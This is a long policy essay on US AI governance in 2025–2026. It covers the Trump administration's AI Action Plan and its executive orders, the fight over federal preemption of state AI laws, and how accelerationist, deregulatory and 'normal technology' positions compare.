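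Weakening the FTC to help AI companies would undercut the deregulators' own argument that existing law is enough. Deregulators could fairly reply that an agency can stretch an old law too far, and that correcting only such mistakes would leave existing law intact. But the plan's test, which an accelerationist would readily accept, is the burden on innovation, not whether the FTC interpreted the law correctly.

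The plan also puts pressure on states. Agencies that fund AI would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. The plan adds that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws", but it doesn't explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one.

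Suppose a state required hospitals to tell patients whenever AI had helped diagnose them. Under the plan, its hospitals could receive federal warnings about cyberattacks and use new federal standards for medical AI. But the state could lose money for retraining nurses if a federal official decided that the disclosure law made AI grants less effective. Both outcomes could follow from the plan's first two pillars, and a reader's opinion of the plan might well depend on which seemed more likely.

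### The three orders signed the same day

Trump signed three executive orders when he announced the plan. Ramzanali argued in MIT Technology Review that these mattered more than the plan itself. The plan's limited force supports his argument, since it only makes recommendations, while a president can use an executive order to tell agencies what they must do. Ball also says that the provisions of executive orders that get carried out are the ones with deadlines. Each order addresses a different pillar of the plan, and none is mainly about resilience or protecting people from harm.

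The first order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), limits which language models agencies may buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma a model must not favor. New contracts must include these principles. A company that breaks them and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time may have to pay to remove its model.

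In the order, the White House acknowledges that government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work, and presents the rule as a limit on federal purchases. The government, like any customer, may choose products it trusts. But developers generally sell similar models to everyone, so the rule could also affect the models the public uses. Officials would also have to decide what counts as neutral, which should worry deregulators who put free speech first.

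The rule does little for speed or safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor might like that a company can partly comply by disclosing its evaluations or its system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model.

The second order, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), combines deregulation with subsidies. It speeds up environmental reviews and offers federal land for large data centers and the factories and power plants that supply them. It also directs the Commerce Department to offer financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what a project produces. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. Cabinet secretaries can also designate other projects.

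Few startups could meet either threshold, so the order mostly helps the companies whose power Ramzanali wants to limit. Someone who wanted government to leave the market alone would object to the subsidies.

The third order created the American AI Exports Program. Under the order (Federal Register, 2025), groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages, which combine everything from chips to finished applications. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* explains that selected packages get priority and access to federal support, such as loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance.

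The plan describes this as the "diffusion of American technology", but Narayanan and Kapoor use "diffusion" differently. They want organizations to learn to use AI well, whoever made it, while the White House mainly wants to keep allies from depending on China. It was less strict about selling to China itself. Just Security noted that the White House had approved sales of an Nvidia chip there a week before the plan's release.

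### How people received the plan

Ball had expected critics on all sides to attack the plan as reckless. Instead it was well received, which he says made government officials more eager to carry it out.

Some people with no particular interest in deregulation also praised parts of the plan. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called the plan's support for open-source AI a surprise and a possible opportunity for countries such as Britain. A statement collected in Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* welcomed the support for open models, evaluations and security, but called the plan "highly unbalanced" because it did so little about the ways AI could hurt people. A supporter of the normal-technology program would probably have had a similar view.

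Others objected to the plan as a whole. *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, accused the administration of ignoring well-documented harms. It also described the funding conditions as a partial return of the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate had just rejected. The head of the Climate Justice Alliance told Tech Policy Press that the plan "opens the floodgates" for technology and oil companies.

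EPIC is right that the plan gives little attention to harms that have already happened. But the plan does address one of them, fake audio and video, by recommending ways for courts to detect fabricated evidence. It also cites a law against sexual deepfakes that Trump had already signed.

Free-market groups disagreed with one another. In *Trump’s New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, James Pethokoukis (2025) credited the administration with honestly presenting a policy for competing with other countries rather than a blueprint for a world of superintelligence. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI Action Plan* praised the effort to cut red tape and the neutrality rules but described parts of the orders as having a "top-down, government-first posture". It warned that government money could shape the industry no matter who was president.

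Less predictably, the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, in effect asked for more attention to state capacity. In *The New US AI Action Plan’s Missed Opportunity*, it criticized the plan for lacking a broader regulatory framework, without which, it argued, the more ambitious proposals had little connection to real institutions.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

The most thorough public audit is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which counts 103 recommendations. As of August 27, 2026, agencies had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and were still working on nine. The status of the remaining 33 could not be verified publicly, though agencies may have worked on some of them in secret.

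These totals make the plan look more successful than it was. The Wilson Center found that agencies did best where they only had to publish or announce something, and worse where they needed money, construction, or the agreement of companies and other governments. Its findings on particular provisions are more useful:

| Provision | Who would favor it | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating AI models | Both camps | Published evaluations, but no public evidence of how agencies use them |
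| Computing power for researchers | Normal-technology program | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students supported |
| A financial market for computing power | Both camps, for different reasons | Not created by the government |
| Retraining workers | Normal-technology program | About $50 million in grants announced |
| Enforced screening of DNA orders | Normal-technology program | No new enforcement mechanism found |
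| Review of federal rules | Deregulators | Public asked for comments in September 2025 |
| Pressure on state AI laws | Deregulators | An executive order and a Justice Department task force |
| Faster permits for data centers | Accelerationists and deregulators | First projects enrolled, but no proof of shorter waits |
| Exports program | Race accelerationists | 78 applications, but no priority packages named |

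The measures for diffusion did fairly well. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* reports that the government launched a platform in August 2025 that lets agencies test and use various AI tools. The Pentagon opened its own in December and reported more than 1.5 million users by June. High use doesn't prove that the tools improve anyone's work. The Government Accountability Office also found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. Without a record of what went wrong, other agencies may well repeat the same bad purchases.

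The Energy Department also announced about $1.9 billion to improve power lines. This spending is industrial policy, but Narayanan and Kapoor want a reliable grid too.

The plan's resilience measures made less progress. The DNA screening rule was the plan's clearest new safety duty, but the Wilson Center found neither the enforcement the plan had called for nor a way for suppliers to warn one another about suspicious customers. Federally funded researchers still had to follow screening rules from 2024, though those rely on suppliers attesting that they comply. The evaluations named in the audit all concern Chinese models, so they reveal little about the American models that most Americans use. An administration that valued AI mainly as a way to beat China would likely produce this pattern of more progress on adoption than on protection.

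The plan's deregulatory measures had the most legal force. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and tied it to federal grants, and in January the Justice Department created a task force to fight such laws in court. These steps turned a recommendation to consider a state's "regulatory climate" into a program of legal challenges. The review of federal rules moved more slowly, perhaps because repealing a regulation usually requires much the same procedure as writing one.

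The Wilson Center's account does not cover the FTC review, the center for sharing information about threats, or the "woke AI" rules. So the evidence that deregulation prevailed is strong for state regulation but incomplete for federal enforcement.

Ramzanali's argument about the orders holds up reasonably well. Two of the three led quickly to working programs, and the Commerce Department began the exports program within three months. But an order couldn't make other countries buy American AI or get a power plant built. By the end of August, no loans for export packages had been publicly documented, and the audit found no completed data centers that could be attributed to the plan. Ball had predicted that opposition to AI would mostly be local resistance to data centers. The November 2026 ballot measures largely proved him right about the resistance, although states also kept passing AI laws.

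By then the administration had also departed from its own plan. Whitford and Dress (2026) reported in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on national security looked prescient after AI's advances in hacking, but that the White House had "veered from that policy document" in responding to them. The plan had recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers, but it contained nothing like the order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

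The administration returned to cooperation in September, with an executive order and an industry accord on what it called "super intelligence", a term that appears nowhere in the plan. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A task force would carry out the accord with six frontier developers, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) noted that the director of national intelligence could let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Kapoor and Narayanan have also proposed standards for how AI companies govern themselves. But if the largest developers write such standards, smaller competitors may have to follow rules they had no part in making.

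## Federal preemption of state AI laws

By late November 2026, Congress had passed no general override of state AI laws. Republicans tried twice in 2025 to attach one to a larger bill, and President Trump then sought a similar result through lawsuits, conditions on grants and statements by federal agencies. Supporting preemption doesn't make someone an accelerationist, because Congress could replace state laws with a stricter national rule.

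### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget reconciliation bill in which Republicans had included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Bullock (2025) explains in *AI Federalism* that the moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing virtually any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate can pass a reconciliation bill by a simple majority. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes, so Republicans would have had to win over seven Democrats.

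Senators repeatedly revised the moratorium, shortening it to five years, exempting "generally applicable" laws, and renaming it a "temporary pause". They also replaced the House's flat ban with one that applied only to states that accepted new money from BEAD, a federal program that subsidizes broadband. A state could have kept enforcing its AI laws by turning the money down.

In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, but preemption was more popular than that margin suggests. Bullock notes that many Republicans in Congress, and one or two influential Democrats, still considered it a priority that autumn. But he also saw more politicians rejecting the idea of preempting state rules without setting federal ones.

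Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they wanted to add preemption to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Opponents would have had to accept preemption or vote against the defense bill. Congress passed the bill without preemption.

### The executive order

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that differing state rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups, that some laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their own borders. The objection about bias does not depend on state laws differing, since it would apply equally if all 50 states had the same law.

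The order could not override any state law by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's director, Alan Butler, who wrote that the president lacks "the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Butler is right, because preemption has to come from the Constitution, a treaty, a statute, or a regulation that a statute authorizes.

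Trump therefore relied on powers the executive branch already had. He told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money left over for purposes other than building networks. This funding condition went further than the Action Plan, which had only suggested that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. The Senate had just refused to enact a similar condition, and that refusal would help any state that sued over this one.

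The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to identify onerous state AI laws, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order singled out only Colorado's law.

On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join xAI's lawsuit against the Colorado act. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued among other things that the act burdened interstate commerce and was too vague. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

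A ruling that accepted that argument would have struck down Colorado's law without creating a national standard. It would also have made a similar federal law hard to defend, because Congress is bound by much the same guarantee. The lawsuit therefore challenged the requirements themselves, whether a state or Congress imposed them.

Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but it is unclear how much, because Governor Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original. In a separate xAI lawsuit against California's AB 2013, a law on disclosing training data, the trial court had already refused to suspend the law. xAI appealed.

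The Federal Trade Commission tried another approach, voting 2–0 on July 1 to seek comments on a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption means that a state law gives way, even though Congress never said so, because a company can't obey both the state and federal laws or because the state law obstructs the federal one. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In a policy statement, the agency can at most announce how it reads its own statute, and judges may read it differently.

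Deregulators expect the FTC to use general consumer law against companies that hurt people. The agency's theory is awkward for them because it proposed using that law against a state that was trying to protect people.

### The bills of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House issued a legislative framework whose central request was for Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and create a "minimally burdensome national standard" (eWeek, *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*). The four-page document made 27 recommendations, by Digital Health Insights' count (*White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress*, 2026), and was not binding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

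The framework also covered child safety and free speech, so it would not have left a complete regulatory gap. But it opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. The James Madison Institute saw the innovation section as essentially what free-market advocates had wanted for years.

Members of Congress produced several more detailed proposals. The most important came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June they published a draft, the Great American AI Act, and soon followed it with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft.

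In September, Senate negotiators were working on a third proposal, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Politico published a fourth, a confidential draft that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Anthropic said the draft's preemption clause was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

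| Proposal | What the federal government would do | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Set requirements for frontier developers | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Require transparency and independent assessments from developers that spend heavily on AI research | The power to put new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
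| Senate draft (September) | Impose a duty of care and gain the power to block unsafe models | State AI laws |
| Anthropic's leaked draft (October) | Block a model if it could show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Some state laws, in wording the company said it would revise |

The June draft shows that a bill can set a federal standard for one subject and leave a gap in another. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would have overridden AB 2013, which requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. The federal duties would have covered only frontier developers, so startups would no longer have had to publish summaries. The draft would also have displaced part of a California law that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video, and NIST would have written voluntary standards instead.

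LawAI, the legal think tank that also published Bullock's essay, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI. But it opposed passing the draft as written and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The FRONTIER Act partly met the request for narrower preemption. It would preserve generally applicable law, protections for minors, and rules for people who deploy or use AI. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group concerned with AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the audit provisions.

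### The patchwork argument

Each of these attempts rests partly on the claim that 50 sets of state rules would damage the AI industry. That claim depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

The patchwork argument for preemption depends first on states passing laws that differ. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a count by New York University researchers that found 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024. Most of these laws were narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and 17 regulated AI in political advertising. Many other laws only set up study groups or funded research. Only Colorado had put broad duties on developers, and it has since dropped them.

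These figures also show how much state law the moratorium would have blocked. The advertising rules single out AI, so they would clearly have been open to preemption, while a general law against fraud would have survived. The ban would also have applied to later laws. If Congress had passed the House version, California, New York and Illinois probably could not have enforced their frontier safety laws until 2035.

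The argument for preemption also requires that the differences between state laws be expensive for companies. Thierer, like Andreessen and Horowitz, says compliance costs hurt small companies most. This is a good objection to AB 2013, which has no size threshold, but a poor one to SB 53, whose heavier duties apply only to very large developers. Bullock judged that the state AI laws then in effect did not significantly burden anyone who develops or deploys AI.

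State rules can differ without contradicting each other. A company that reports every critical safety incident within 72 hours, and imminent dangers within 24, can meet the deadlines in California, New York and Illinois. It still has to file with three offices and check three sets of definitions, which adds to its compliance costs. Dozens of incompatible definitions of "high risk" would add far more, but so far they are mostly a prediction.

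Bullock compares worries about state overregulation with worries about existential risk because both are currently speculative. Deregulators think government should wait for evidence of concrete harm before acting. By that standard, Congress should wait for evidence that state laws have hurt AI companies before it overrides them. Deregulators can reply that the cases differ because preemption restricts governments, not private people. That reply is reasonable, but it won't satisfy someone who loses a state law's protection.

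Another premise is that AI is a national market, so one state's rule affects everyone. Fu and Phillips-Robins think this is largely true of model development, because training a model costs a great deal, serving one more customer costs little, and developers sell much the same product everywhere. It is much less true of particular uses. A state that regulates mortgages or cars can regulate the use of AI in them without deciding anything for other states.

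Finally, the federal replacement has to be lighter than the state laws, or at least better, and Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that it may not be. Critics have long accused national regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FDA of slowing innovation more than safety requires. Even if accelerationists win preemption from this Congress, the next one could create a strict federal agency.

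Supporters of preemption often also cite the race with China. In TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, a leader of Leading the Future says that a patchwork of state laws will "slow us in the race against China". The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* replies that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and has caught up anyway. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that regulation itself loses the race, but it doesn't address the patchwork argument, because China's rules are national.

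### States as regulators

Bullock begins the case for leaving states some authority with electricity, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's favorite examples of a normal technology. Americans began using electricity at home in the 1880s. Cities regulated it first, and states took over much of the work starting in 1907. By 1935, alternating current had made long-distance transmission practical, and courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales. Congress that year gave a federal commission authority over interstate wholesale sales, while states kept authority over retail sales.

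Nobody in 1890 could have designed the division of authority over electricity between the states and the federal government, because nobody knew what the industry would look like. Bullock writes that if Congress had barred states from regulating electricity, federal officials would have had to license electricians and decide which towns should bury their power lines. He thinks authority over AI should be divided in the same way, with the federal government gradually overriding narrow kinds of state law after seeing how those laws work.

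This argument is more persuasive if AI spreads slowly. Governments had half a century to work out how to regulate electricity. If adaptation to AI also takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, states have time to try different laws and Congress has time to correct their mistakes. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in five years could reasonably want Congress to decide sooner, starting with the questions about frontier models.

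States can also learn from one another, though only if someone studies the results. CSIS describes states as "laboratories of democracy" for AI rules. Texas legislators considered a bill like Colorado's but narrowed it drastically before passing it. They may have done so because they learned from Colorado, or only because of Texas politics.

One argument for federal action should appeal to Narayanan and Kapoor because it focuses on diffusion. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that the states moving fastest to regulate AI already have the highest rates of adoption. If their laws make AI products worse or scarcer everywhere, much of the harm will fall on people in states that have barely started to use AI, as it did on rural states when electricity reached them late. But a California rule can slow adoption in Mississippi only if it changes what companies sell there, and a requirement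 to publish a safety framework is unlikely to do that.

The history that Fu and Phillips-Robins collected suggests three main reasons why Congress has overridden state law on new technologies:

- *Conflicting rules in a national industry.* California limited car emissions in the early 1960s. The industry called for national standards once states such as New York and Pennsylvania considered limits of their own. In 1967 Congress agreed to override the states but let California seek a waiver, which left carmakers with two standards at most.
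- *A single outlier.* In 2014 Vermont required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a weaker federal rule in its place. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no extra risk, and about half the states had similar proposals pending.
- *Federal expertise.* Few states could employ the scientists needed to judge new drugs or the inspectors needed to watch nuclear plants.

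The last reason applies best to frontier AI, especially to risks such as biological weapons, as long as the federal government keeps its experts. Staff losses at NIST and problems at its testing center weaken that case. An outlier state law is a weak reason for preemption now that Colorado has backed away from its own. Vermont's example also suggests that Congress doesn't need to act in advance, since it can move quickly when a state law threatens a national industry.

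### Empty preemption

*Empty* preemption bars states from regulating something without creating a federal rule on the same subject. Leading the Future's advocacy arm accepts it. Its head, Nathan Leamer, confirmed to TechCrunch that the group supports preemption even without new federal consumer protections for AI. He thinks people would still be protected because they could sue under fraud and product liability laws.

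Leamer's position is consistent, and calling it "empty" is slightly unfair if those general laws work. How well they work is uncertain because AI companies are arguing in court that product liability law does not cover chatbots.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is also a respectable precedent for preemption that deregulates. It reduced federal control over airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and stopped states from filling the gap. But Bullock stresses that it was narrow. States kept their laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and even the licensing of pilots. After decades of experience with air travel, Congress also knew what it was deregulating. The 2025 moratorium would have covered nearly all AI-specific law at a time when hardly anyone knew what the technology would require.

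A flat moratorium might also have been unconstitutional. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress can't just forbid states to pass laws in some field and has to create a federal scheme that governs private conduct. Drafters might be able to satisfy this requirement by giving companies a federal right to build AI free of state rules. The Court has interpreted the airline law as giving airlines a similar right. The condition on broadband money would have avoided the problem because states could have refused the money.

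BSA (2026), a software trade group, proposes that a federal rule override only state laws on the same issue. Bullock recommends almost the same thing. If Congress required transparency from frontier developers and protected their whistleblowers, it could override the matching parts of SB 53 but would have no reason to override state laws on self-driving cars. The agreement between a trade group and a scholar at LawAI suggests that at least part of the industry mainly wants consistency. A company that insists on broad preemption with no federal rule probably wants less regulation.

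### Three hypothetical bills

Three hypothetical bills illustrate the difference. The positions attributed to Narayanan and Kapoor here are inferred from their support for polycentricity and for rules on concrete harms, not from a statement by either of them about preemption.

Congress could bar states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years without setting a federal standard, while leaving general law in place. Accelerationists should support this, since it removes obstacles without adding any. A deregulator who trusts general law can support it too, although a libertarian who fears a powerful central government may hesitate to let Congress override state legislatures. Narayanan and Kapoor should oppose it because it would end incident reports that governments could use to learn what is going wrong, as well as Colorado's duty to tell applicants when a hiring tool has been used to evaluate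 them. It would also remove authority from many regulators at once without transferring it to another.

Under a disclosure standard, developers of the largest models must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to a federal agency. In return, states may no longer regulate the safety of those models. Congress provides no new money.

Most accelerationists could accept this bill if it ended stricter state rules, and deregulators such as Thierer would see one national rule as an improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor would find the choice hard. They want mandatory transparency, and the bill would require it for the first time of developers that operate only in states without such laws. But Illinois would lose its yearly audits, and the federal agency might not have enough staff to read the reports. Because three state laws are already in place, the bill could easily leave the country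 with less oversight than it has now.

If this bill kept its disclosure duties but no longer preempted state law, accelerationists would have little reason to vote for it, because they would accept those duties only in exchange for preemption. Narayanan and Kapoor would like the bill better without preemption. Deregulators would probably split, since some value disclosure for its own sake.

The bill adds yearly safety audits of the largest models and public summaries of incidents, and it gives the federal testing center $100 million a year. It overrides state law only on the subjects it covers. States can still regulate hiring tools and chatbots, and their attorneys general can enforce the federal standard.

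Food labeling law is a precedent for that last provision. When food companies asked Congress to override state labeling laws, it wrote tough national rules that states could enforce but not change. An AI law on this model would give companies one set of rules to follow and let states enforce them too, in case the federal agency did nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably support this bill, though they might worry that it would fix a single standard too early. Someone who cares only about speed would oppose the audits unless they replaced something slower. A race accelerationist might still want a well-funded testing center, because it could examine Chinese models and help protect American ones. Most deregulators would object to requiring audits before anyone had shown harm, even if they welcomed the narrow preemption.

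Congress could later cut the funded bill's money and leave its preemption clause in place, a risk that matters most to the people who would like the bill. Congress sets funding every year but seldom repeals a preemption clause. If it cut the center's budget to $10 million, states would still be unable to act, and the funded standard would become much like the disclosure bill. Congress could prevent this by making preemption lapse whenever funding fell below a set level. Supporters of preemption who want a national standard should have no trouble accepting that condition.

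### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) describes a debate among Senate Democrats over how to legislate fast enough.

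Trump can veto any AI bill Congress passes, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, as Republicans tried with the defense bill. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect, partly because a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

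Some deregulators see an opportunity in this deadlock. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that because a bill has to survive a veto, the two sides might settle on light rules that address the main concerns.

The bargaining over preemption has already changed. On November 19 Trahan published an explanation of the FRONTIER Act that called for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones in force. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were 72 hours, for example, it would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 48 hours.

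A federal floor suits polycentricity well, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably prefer it to a uniform ceiling. It offers much less to anyone who sincerely wants a single rulebook, because states could still add different requirements above it. Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective, which is easy when comparing deadlines but hard when one state requires audits and another requires detailed public reports.

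Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress usually preempts state law when supporters of regulation can make a deal with an industry that fears many state rules more than one federal rule. A floor would add a federal rule without removing the state rules the industry fears, so companies would have little reason to lobby Trump to sign it. A ceiling would give companies what they want, but many Democrats might not vote for it. More than 250 state lawmakers had recently opposed federal efforts to override their laws, according to an op-ed in Fortune (2026).

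If neither version passes, state laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down. According to the op-ed, California, New York and Illinois would then probably set a de facto national standard. This would give companies some of the consistency they have asked Congress for.

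## Whether the distinction holds in practice

### Borrowed language

In August 2025, less than three weeks after the White House published the AI Action Plan, David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He gave four reasons, according to *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025). He said the leading models performed about equally well and kept overtaking one another, so none was pulling far ahead. Open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. General-purpose models left plenty of work for startups that build products for particular needs. People still had to give a model context, prompt it heavily and check its output before a business got much value from it.

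Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of this. They also see AI as a tool, favor open-weight models and think a capable model is only the start of a useful product. Sacks may even agree with their thesis by their own standard, since they write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone who shares their causal understanding of AI and society subscribes to it.

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Sacks about competition. Sacks thinks rivalry among five American companies "brings out the best in everyone" and keeps any of them from dominating. In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan list American industries in which competing companies neglected safety because the harm fell on other people, including steamboats, mines, meatpacking and garment factories. They say companies stop competing this way once regulation makes them pay for the harm they cause. They worry about this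 more when companies deploy AI than when they develop it, and they want deployment regulated sector by sector.

Sacks's argument about China also depends on AI being less normal. At Davos in January 2026, he said he worried that "we could lose the AI race" if states passed 1,200 different AI laws, as Bove (2026) reports in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. If rivals keep overtaking one another and cheap open models are close behind, no lead lasts long, and it is hard to see why losing one would be a disaster. Sacks could answer that he was describing competition among American companies, and that an ordinary technology such as steel can still decide which country is stronger. That is a fair answer, but he would then be arguing for haste because AI is strategically important and for few rules because it is ordinary.

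Other accelerationists have adopted the phrase "normal technology". The writer Jasmine Sun spent a week in Washington in February 2026 talking to people who work on AI policy. She reports in *my week with the AI populists* (Sun, 2026) that accelerationists know the public finds them unsympathetic and that they have little to offer it besides "beat China". In an online exchange afterward, she said that the more nuanced accelerationists she had met wanted AI to be a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, a tool that makes life easier and fades into the background, like washing machines and high-speed rail. Sun was very sympathetic to this view.

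Narayanan replied that he and Kapoor wanted to offer a positive vision that much of society could support. But he warned that this future "won't happen by default", because it would take a lot of work to get transformative benefits from AI while keeping it a tool. He added that people could accept the technology without accepting its developers' vision of the future.

That reply matters because Sun's two comparisons suggest different roles for government. Washing machines spread because households bought them. High-speed rail needs a government that can plan a route, acquire land and pay for construction over many years, and the United States has built very little of it. Someone who wants AI to end up like a washing machine may think government should mostly stay out of the way, whereas the comparison with rail makes state capacity central.

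Accelerationists' public case is weak, according to Sun, so they have an obvious motive to use a reassuring phrase. But some of them may mean it, and those who do could be persuaded to support more of the program.

Dean Ball, who drafted most of the Action Plan, made the overlap look even wider when he remarked in May 2026 that hard-core accelerationists and anti-AI leftists both deny that AI is transformative. That description fits e/acc poorly, since its founders expect intelligence to spread to the stars. He presumably meant people who respond to proposed AI rules by calling AI just another piece of software. Narayanan and Kapoor don't belong in either group, because they count transformative technologies such as electricity as normal.

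If Ball is right, his remark also weakens the case for grouping people by what they think AI is. Accelerationists and anti-AI leftists would share a belief about AI's importance but want nearly opposite policies. Sacks and Narayanan can likewise agree that AI is a tool but disagree about almost everything government should do with it.

### The equal-effect objection

Suppose Congress rejects a licensing bill, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor have convinced some members that licensing is brittle, but then declines to fund the defenses the two recommend instead. A criminal uses a new model to break into a rural hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel surgeries. Its patients are no better protected than they would have been under an accelerationist government.

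On this argument, the normal-technology program amounts to deregulation whatever its authors intend. The argument needs four premises:

- Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to licensing helps to defeat rules for frontier models.
- Government will not fund the resilience that was supposed to replace those rules.
- The defeated rules would have done some good.
- People should judge a position by its likely effects and not by its authors' intentions.

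The premise about funding has the most support. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming", and the administration has since sought further cuts at the agencies that would do much of the resilience work. They also see an advantage in the fact that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. This should make it easier for the industry to accept, but it also means that taxpayers pay and the companies have little reason to lobby for it.

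It is harder to show that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments defeated any proposed regulation. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 seven months before their 2025 essay appeared, and the companies that opposed the bill had far more money and lobbyists. Still, the essay has had influence. Narayanan and Kapoor counted three New York Times opinion pieces in one month that discussed it in depth. A politician who already opposed licensing could now cite two respected computer scientists who don't work for an AI company.

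The premise also leaves out frontier rules other than licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor advocate disclosure rules, and three states have passed them. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws would have stopped states from enforcing such rules, so a legislature that followed Narayanan and Kapoor would have produced a different result from one that followed the moratorium's supporters. The difference matters less to the hospital, because a published safety framework doesn't fix its software.

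Licensing would also do less good if no one funded resilience. It mainly gives defenders time to prepare, and a hospital without money or security staff would be nearly as exposed after a three-month delay as before it. A supporter of licensing could answer that officials would delay every new model, so criminals would always have to use slightly older ones. That would help, as long as open-weight developers and foreign companies didn't release equivalent models in the meantime.

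A weak state is a problem for both sides, because a lasting licensing system also needs competent officials. Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that if government can't achieve even the relatively easy policies, there is little hope for much more radical ones.

Events in 2026 also contradicted the prediction that the result would be deregulation. Congress had passed no licensing law and resilience was still underfunded, yet in June the administration made Anthropic withdraw two models and got OpenAI to limit the release of a third. The result was improvised control, much as Kapoor and Narayanan had warned, and neither they nor most accelerationists wanted it.

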